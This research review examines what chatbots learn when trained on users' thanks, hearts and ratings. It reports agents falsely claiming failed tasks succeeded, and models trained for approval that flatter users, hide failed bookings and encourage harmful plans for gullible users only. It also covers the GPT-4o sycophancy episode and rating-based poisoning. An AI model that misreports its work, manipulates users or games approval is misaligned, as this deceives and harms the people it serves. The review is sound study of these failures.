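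A better experiment would start with a large set of real complaints that people had checked. One model would rewrite each criticised answer three times. Each time it would get the old answer with either the user's complaint, just an instruction to improve the answer, or a criticism that a language model had written after checking the answer itself. The researchers would then train three copies of a model, one on each set of rewrites, with the same filters and number of examples.

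The test would use new requests from people who hadn't complained. A computer could check the answers to some of these, such as requests for code. For the rest, the people who made the requests would choose between the copies' answers without knowing which copy wrote which, so the result wouldn't depend on an LLM judge. The differences may be small, as they were for Jin and colleagues, so each copy would need several training runs.

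If the first copy beat only the second, criticism would be useful but developers could get it from a model. If it also beat the third, users would be supplying something the model couldn't.

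## What a "thank you" shows when the user cannot check the result

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. Their method relied on users praising mostly good answers. Liu and colleagues found that users sometimes praise a chatbot for going along with an improper request. Even when the request is proper, a user may sound pleased with a poor result for at least three reasons. In these invented examples, someone has asked an assistant to cancel a hotel booking and get the deposit back.

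| Reason | What happened | What the user writes |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | The assistant admitted that it couldn't cancel the booking. | "Thanks so much for trying, I'll ring them myself." |
| Settling for less | The assistant cancelled the booking but got a voucher instead of the money. | "I guess a voucher will do." |
| Ignorance of the outcome | The assistant reported that it had cancelled the booking, but it hadn't. | "Perfect, thank you!" |

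A careful reader can see the problem in the first two replies, because "for trying" and "I guess" suggest that the user got less than they wanted. The third reply has no such clue. The user is sincere but mistaken, so someone could read the reaction correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the booking.

### Politeness to computers

People tend to be kind when the person asking for an opinion is the one being judged. Reeves and Nass (1996) imagine phoning a reader to ask about their own book. The reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less generous if somebody else phoned.

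*Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people show computers the same politeness. Thirty people did a task with a text-based computer, then rated its performance using the same computer, an identical one or paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher and more uniform ratings than the others. A second study, with 30 people and computers that used a voice, had the same result.

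These groups were small, and later attempts to repeat the finding have failed. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original script with 132 people. A computer taught them 20 facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. In the original experiment, the average rating was 5.6 when given on the same computer and 4.5 when given on the other one. In the repeat, both averages were 5.7. FORRT, which keeps a record of replications, also lists a failed 2020 attempt by Leichtmann and Nitsch to extend the work of Nass and colleagues to robots.

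Heyselaar suggests that people are polite only to technology that is new to them, which might still include chatbots. Alternatively, people may have assumed that both computers shared their data and so been polite to both. The computer in these experiments asked people for their opinion of it, so the results are more relevant to solicited ratings than to a "thanks" that a user types unprompted in the middle of a chat.

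Research suggests that people feel less need to be considerate to machines than to other people. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared how people respond to a machine and to an equally capable person. People were less generous to machines and less concerned about treating them morally, although they were about as satisfied with the interaction. Politeness was not one of the 23 kinds of response analysed, so this is only indirect evidence about thanks.

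More direct evidence comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 451 people played customers of an automated service agent. A word-matching program found polite language in 15.3 percent of their messages. Some participants were openly annoyed, and one asked why the agent couldn't "just waive the fees".

A user can also be polite while correcting a chatbot. In an example from *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), one user writes "Great work thank you, great length!" and then tells the chatbot not to move on to future topics.

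### Learning every night from the day's reactions

If a model learns from a few polite thank-yous for failed work, the damage could be small, or it could grow as the model repeats the failures and learns from them again. Kongsilp tested which happens, using simulated users and two small language models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Models this small can run on a phone, where they could learn from a user without sending the conversations elsewhere.

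Each day, the model attempted 30 tasks. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained overnight on these "lessons" and others from recent days. Kongsilp tracked its progress with regular exams on separate tasks. He ran 127 of these simulated lives, the longest lasting a year.

Most of them took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The table shows the average exam score out of 100 after two weeks for each of the five kinds of judge. The last judge's score comes from a second experiment with the same simulated user.

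| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score for the purchase | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose to give, with no risk of misreading it | 41.6 |
| Self | The model's own opinion of its attempt | 27.0 |
| Self with comments | The model's opinion after reading what the user said | 23.1 |
| Reaction reader | A separate model's reading of the user's request and reaction | 39.7 |

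Without any training, the model scored 14.2. Models that judged themselves improved for about a week, then lost most of that gain. Kongsilp also ran five separate lives with the "self with comments" judge for a full year, and their average score at the end was 5.

The reaction reader was another small model, which stayed the same throughout each life. It received the user's request, the words of the user's reaction and the kind of move the user made next, such as leaving or repeating the request, but not what the shopping model had done. It labelled the user's opinion of the result as "exactly right", "acceptable", "partly wrong", "wrong" or "unclear". "Hmm" and silence counted as unclear, and the shopping model learned nothing from them.

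### Thanks for trying

In those first experiments, the simulated user was easy to interpret because it said "perfect" only after a correct purchase. Kongsilp then introduced a user that could also settle for less than it wanted, complain politely, give up or move on without comment. A language model wrote this user's reactions. Kongsilp tested a second version of the reader, trained on a wider range of reactions, with this user in five lives.

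Two of the five reached scores of 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had learned that night from one, two or three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up and the reader took this for success. In one, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left, and the reader gave the conversation its top score.

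These lessons were so harmful partly because the task was so simple. Before training, the model completed a purchase in only 19 percent of exam tasks, usually because it ran out of steps. Nearly all of its improvement came from learning to complete purchases, so lessons in which it bought nothing taught it the opposite. At least 96 percent of the lessons the three collapsed models learned from were failures.

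The third version of the reader scored a reaction only if it first classified it as a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, settling and silence did not count as clear verdicts. On reactions recorded in the earlier lives, this version misclassified 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints as success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second version. However, it recognised only 59 percent of plain acceptances, down from 70 percent.

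With this reader, four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 that models reached when the judge knew the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, no better than models that judged themselves. Their lessons were still good, with only 2 to 10 percent failures, but they had about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the judge knew the outcome.

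Kongsilp doesn't know why the gains faded. A shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, but lives with even fewer lessons kept their gains for two weeks in the earlier experiment. Limiting the judge that knew the outcome to two lessons a day would test whether the shortage was responsible.

Across 97 two-week lives in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that more failures always went with a lower score. Kongsilp points out that this figure is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures for the judge to choose from. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 when the lives whose judge knew the outcome are left out.

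The first night gives better evidence because every model started at about the same level. Across the three versions of the reader, seven lives learned from a failure that night, and six of them collapsed. None of the other thirteen collapsed, although one learned nothing and stayed at 6.

### Sincere thanks for failed work

The shopper could always see what the model had bought, but the customer in Kongsilp's last experiment saw only the conversation. That experiment used a benchmark called τ²-bench, in which the models worked in customer service for an airline and a shop. Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, and success depended on whether the agent had made the right changes in a database.

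The third version of the reader accepted 444 conversations as lessons, but only 89 of them (20 percent) had succeeded. In the other 80 percent, the agent failed and the customer thanked it anyway. One customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't do this, but the customer said "C'est parfait" and thanked it. The reader correctly rated the customer as fully satisfied, with 99 percent confidence.

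After 30 days, the larger model's success rate across all exam tasks had fallen from 23 to 4 percent. On airline tasks, it fell from 25 to 2 percent, while models that learned from true outcomes ended at 35 percent. The smaller model's overall rate fell less, from 21 to 15 percent. Each combination of model and judge had only three lives, so the clearest result is the larger model's drop on airline tasks.

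Ignorance may not explain every failure that users gave thanks for. Kongsilp also ran the reader on conversations from before any training. In the shop, it found approval after 50 percent of successes and 6 percent of failures. For the airline, it found approval after 6 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, so a customer's thanks were a bad sign. This is probably because some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the rules, and customers have more reason to thank an agent that wrongly grants the request. These customers aren't mistaken about the result, but the airline would still not want its agent to learn from their thanks.

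Agents also give their users false information. In one part of *Experience Rot* (2026), 347 of 348 failed runs ended with a message reporting the task as done. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code claimed success after 82 percent of its failed attempts, and Codex did so after 71 percent. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users often thought failed computer tasks were complete, partly because the agent's last message misreported the outcome. A user who believes such a message will naturally thank the agent.

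### Simulated customers and real ones

All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and Kongsilp set the shopper to give up half the time after the model bought nothing. Real people may give up less politely. In the experiment with 451 people, 49 percent of messages from customers simulated by GPT-4o contained polite language, about three times the human rate. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users were always polite, while real users were mostly neutral. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that real users are often confrontational after a service failure.

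So Kongsilp's shopping experiments may exaggerate how often thanks hide a known failure. They also don't test the third reader fairly, because Kongsilp wrote its instructions after seeing the second reader fail and included an example almost identical to the shopper's thanks for the loafers. But real users' bluntness would not help much when they don't know anything has gone wrong.

Some users give up without complaining. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 conversations on Claude's website and found an obstacle to the user's goal in about half. In 78.7 percent of those, users took active steps to deal with it. In most of the rest, they left the problem to the chatbot or dropped the subject. A developer who took the lack of a complaint as satisfaction would misread these conversations.

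People's judgments of success can be poor too. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 customer-service transcripts without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5 percent had failed, compared with 57.3 percent of the whole sample, so their satisfaction did not indicate success. However, the raters were reading other people's conversations, and a real customer might have noticed more.

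The 451 people who played customers judged 70.6 percent of officially failed tasks successful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues mostly blame the automatic check, which can fail an agent for finding a different but acceptable solution. Kongsilp used a later, related benchmark, so some of the failed conversations in which the user thanked the agent may also have been acceptable. It is unlikely that most were, because training on them left the larger model almost unable to do airline tasks, while training on officially successful conversations did not.

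The models' size also matters. Kongsilp notes that larger models might judge their own work better. A few bad training examples might also harm them less, especially if a developer mixed reactions from thousands of users. In the shopping lives that collapsed, a single failure could make up most of the first night's training. But collecting more thanks wouldn't help if four in five of them followed failures.

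### When people pretend to understand

Listeners also give misleading signals in human conversation, since someone who says "yeah" or "uh-huh" is only claiming to understand. Ben might say "yeah" to Ana's directions because he is embarrassed to ask her to repeat them.

The listener's next action often shows that he was only pretending to understand. If Ben sets off up the hill instead of down it, Ana can see at once that he didn't understand. The same is true of a builder who nods at an instruction and then picks up the wrong block.

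People who ask a stranger for directions usually say thank you before they start walking, so their thanks can't show that the directions were right. If they get lost, the stranger may never find out. The hotel guest is in much the same position when they end the chat with "Perfect, thank you!" They may discover from a bank statement weeks later that the booking wasn't cancelled and ring the hotel, but the chat won't include any of this.

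When Ben pretends to understand, he knows that he didn't, but Ana can't see this directly. The hotel guest, unlike Ben, doesn't know the truth, which here is whether the booking still exists. The hotel's computer records that, and the assistant or its developer may be able to check it.

### Abstaining, checking and watching what users do

Kongsilp's first recommendation is to learn nothing from unclear reactions. This helps when users are being polite or settling for less, but those reactions are hard to recognise. The 32-billion-parameter model that labelled the third reader's training examples marked about half of the politely unhappy reactions as approval, even though it had written them itself. It also accepted about a quarter of the reactions in which users settled for less. Abstaining loses useful training data too, since the third reader let the shopping model learn from only 10 to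 13 percent of its good attempts. The recommendation can't help with the cancelled flights, because the customer's thanks were clear.

When the user cannot check the result, somebody else has to. Kongsilp advises developers to trust a user's verdict only when the user could have checked the result, and to add lessons from verified successes where possible. An agent can do some of the checking itself. In one set of runs in *Experience Rot*, agents first made a change in an outdated way. Of the 97 that then read back what they had written, 94 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that didn't.

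An outside judge also does better with more evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues gave an LLM judge the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions. Of the conversations this judge accepted, 20.0 percent had failed, compared with 40.2 percent of all conversations. A second judge, which saw only the conversation and rated how it felt to the customer, did little better than accepting conversations at random.

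Checking outcomes doesn't work for a poem or a piece of advice, because no database records whether it was good. Even where checking works, the verified lessons may come mostly from one kind of task. In Kongsilp's customer-service experiment, about three quarters of them came from airline support, where the models succeeded most often. The larger model's score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32 to 10 percent.

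Kongsilp also proposes learning from what users do as well as from what they say. A shopper may thank the assistant but buy nothing. A returned pair of shoes, a cancelled order or a second request for the same thing can reveal a failure that the user hadn't noticed when they said thank you. Users' actions would also give developers something to learn from when users write nothing.

Nobody has tested this over a long simulated life, and some of the evidence would arrive weeks late. Actions also need interpretation, since someone may settle for the wrong shoes because sending them back is too much trouble.

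## What happens when a model is trained to win approval

The assistant accidentally misled the hotel guest who wrote "Perfect, thank you!" for a cancellation that never happened. If a developer then rewards the assistant for every thank-you, false reports of success bring the same reward as true ones and are easier to produce.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose many people ask a chatbot whether their job application letters are ready to send, and most of the letters need work. The chatbot gives either an accurate answer that lists the problems or a flattering one that calls the letter excellent. Of the users who get the accurate answer, 30 percent thank the chatbot, compared with 50 percent of those who get the flattering one. At first, the chatbot flatters one user in ten.

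Out of 1,000 users, 900 get the accurate answer and 270 of them say thanks. The other 100 get the flattering answer and 50 say thanks. A developer can read these reactions without doing harm, and learns that people enjoy hearing that their letter is excellent. But if the developer trains the model to give the two answers in the same proportions as in the 320 thanked answers, flattery spreads. It made up 10 percent of all answers but 16 percent of the thanked ones, so the next version flatters 16 percent of users. After five rounds it flatters 59 percent, and after ten, 95 percent. The share of users who say thanks rises from 32 to 49 percent, so the developer sees steady improvement while more people send off bad letters.

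*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves the general principle that optimizing for a reward makes a model more sycophantic if flattering answers are overrepresented among its high-scoring ones. This condition doesn't always hold. If users had thanked the chatbot more often for the accurate answer, the same training would have made flattery rarer.

So a lot depends on how much people prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured this in three datasets of people's choices between answers. In one, paid workers judging which answer was more helpful chose the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries.

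Much of this preference for agreement is harmless, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. But when users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore seems to depend heavily on who is choosing and what they were asked to judge.

A weak preference can still grow if developers keep training on it. If 33 percent of users had thanked the chatbot for flattery, rather than 50 percent, it would have taken about 23 rounds of training, rather than five, for flattery to reach half of its answers.

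Existing models may have picked up most of their sycophancy before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92 percent as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But each model had a single stage of preference training on prepared data, so the study can't show what repeated training on live reactions would do.

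### Training for hearts

Meta has tried something close to that with its chatbot, where users could hold a finger on a message to give it a heart. They did this for about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained versions of Llama 3 to score well on it and on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million messages from real users.

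| Weight given to hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models trained for hearts became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished, and it did so repeatedly to one user who typed gibberish. Han and colleagues traced this to users' habit of giving a heart at the end of a chat, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to get one. Users gave the heart partly to close the conversation, like the "okay" that ends one stage of a task, but the training rewarded the goodbye as if the heart were praise for it.

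The researchers write that hearts rose by up to 28 percent while the model stayed helpful and safe. This claim is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent fall in the helpfulness score, and it fits the milder version better. They also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

### Harmful answers for a few users

An unwanted goodbye is a mild fault. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training for approval could also produce much worse behaviour. All their users were simulated, in four settings:

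- **Therapy:** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement.
- **Booking:** The booking system failed, which users couldn't see, and they disliked being told about the error.
- **Advice:** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did, they enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the chat more kindly.
- **Politics:** Users approved of answers that agreed with their opinions.

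The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and mostly behaved well. Within a few rounds of training on the simulated ratings, it began encouraging harmful plans and leaving out their risks. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It also agreed with extreme political views. The larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, changed in similar ways.

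At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. That is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers reduced the share to 2 percent. The trained model still encouraged those users' harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the users who rewarded this behaviour from their background descriptions, which portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Removing the explicit mention of gullibility did not prevent the effect.

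The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2 percent of users had rewarded the harmful behaviour, there was no difference. This is probably because the tests used general questions, without the personal details that triggered the harmful answers.

The researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, and they call the advice setting unrealistic, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many real users reward harmful answers. It does show that a developer can't rely on feedback from the other 98 percent to outweigh feedback from those users, because a model can learn to treat the two groups differently.

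These models were small by today's standards, and later tests have covered only parts of the result. Kongsilp's 2026 simulations confirmed that learning from misplaced thanks can ruin an agent, but the simulated customers were mistaken rather than vulnerable. Han and colleagues had real users but did not check whether the model targeted vulnerable ones. Such a check would be most useful in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where heart reactions rose most.

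### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

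The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The *New York Times* journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, put more of the blame on the ratings. They reported that OpenAI's teams had traced the problem to giving too much weight to chats that users liked.

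Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Users complained as soon as the model was released to everyone. One user jokingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

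The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that the trial and the release went so differently because people may prefer a flattering answer when comparing two side by side but hate constant flattery. Someone who shows a chatbot ten letters and hears that all ten are excellent will stop believing it. Training on reactions to single answers could miss this effect.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on measures of long-term usefulness, but it did not describe the change. According to OpenAI figures reported in PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with its successor, GPT-5. This large improvement could have come from many changes in training.

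### Whether unasked reactions would be safer

A thumbs up is a solicited rating, so the GPT-4o episode isn't direct evidence about what users type unasked. But at least one unsolicited signal, how often users came back, was misleading in the same way. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial were more likely to return daily to the version that was later withdrawn. OpenAI still tracks whether people return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but they could equally be returning because they enjoy being flattered. Training on Meta's hearts went wrong too, though hearts are a borderline case because the app provides the button but doesn't ask anyone to press it.

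On the other hand, unsolicited complaints helped expose the GPT-4o problem within two days. People at OpenAI were reading those complaints, and nobody had yet trained the model to avoid them. If a model were penalized for complaints during training, complaints might become rarer either because its answers had improved or because its mistakes had become harder to notice.

A reviewer can inspect a written reaction more easily than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. "Thanks for taking my side", for example, is a reason to look at the answer again. But nobody can read millions of such replies, so developers need a program to interpret them, and that program adds its own mistakes to the users'. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method doesn't label replies as praise or complaint, so reviewers have no labels to check. In large numbers, unsolicited reactions are probably harder to audit than ratings, and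 there is little reason to think they are safer.

### Why people don't always flatter each other

Human speakers also adjust what they say to please a listener, which psychologists call audience tuning. In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and Steven Rholes, people read about a man and then described him to somebody who supposedly liked or disliked him. They gave a kinder description when the listener liked him. Later, their memories of what they had read shifted towards the description they had given. Echterhoff, Higgins and colleagues found in 2008 that this shift was larger when speakers wanted to share the listener's view than when they were being polite or hoping for a reward.

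Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful answer as good for the user, although training had rewarded only the answers. The resemblance may be superficial, since a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it arrived at an answer.

Between people, several things limit this kind of tuning. Ana could please Ben by telling him the station is five minutes away when it is twenty. But if he missed his train, he would trust her less and might tell his friends. A neighbour who overheard might correct her. If she were catching the same train, she would miss it too. And she probably wants Ben to reach the station, whether or not he thanks her. People are warier where these limits are weak, as a tourist is when complimented by a shop assistant who earns commission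 and will never see them again.

A chatbot's maker has a reputation to lose, which is partly why the GPT-4o update lasted only days. But that reputation suffers only if users notice a problem, and most chats have no other listener. In a remark quoted by the AI newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. A separate rater acts a little like the neighbour. A model has a good deal of information about the user it is talking to. Williams and colleagues add that it usually has none about a paid rater, so it can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses.

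The chatbot has no stake of its own in whether Ben catches his train, and training on approval doesn't give it one. A developer who wants the model to have aims other than approval has to reward them separately.

### Learning from corrections and ignoring praise

One defence is to discard praise and learn only from complaints and corrections. In the letter example, this would remove the reward for "excellent". OpenAI's view that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong" also supports this approach. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the approach makes a model less sycophantic.

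Giving no reward for thanks would not have fixed the booking setting, where users objected when they heard about the error. A model could still avoid that complaint by hiding the error. Some corrections are also wrong. When Yang and colleagues had another model argue against correct answers, with growing insistence, the three finished models switched to wrong answers in 43 to 68 percent of cases. Training on every correction would reward more of this switching. Developers would have to learn only from corrections that someone had checked, so the training would depend heavily on the checking.

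### A judge that the model cannot change

Researchers have tested this defence more than any other. The judge might be a reward model or another program that stays the same while the chatbot learns. Kongsilp's judge, a frozen reader of reactions, failed when customers were sincerely mistaken. Han and colleagues' fixed judges of helpfulness and safety did not prevent the needless goodbyes when hearts had a high weight. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only for answers that the helpfulness judge already rates highly, but they left this for later work.

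Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but more often steered people away from booking, which is harder to detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same risk in training models to be truthful, which can reward subtler deception. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.

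A fixed judge can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with LLM judges whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

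### Checking the outcome

In Kongsilp's simulations, models that learned from true outcomes did far better than those that learned from reactions. But rewarding correct outcomes on some tasks doesn't necessarily reduce flattery on others. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested had a final stage of training on answers that a program could verify. Their sycophancy scores rose during that stage in five of six comparisons, once by nearly 12 points. A program also can't verify personal advice, such as whether to leave a job, where flattery may do the most harm.

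### Limits on learning from one user

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's ratings can be enough to put false claims into the answers everyone gets. The obvious precaution is to cap how much any one person's reactions count, which should make this kind of attack harder for someone with a single account. There seems to be no published test of such a cap.

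The cap would do little about the 2 percent of users in the therapy setting, because each of them could stay well under it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2 percent of that is 10 million people.

A developer could let each person's reactions affect only their own chatbot. This would protect other users from the effects of those reactions, but a person who rewards flattery would get more of it. Information about the user can also make a chatbot more flattering, even without training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, putting a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.
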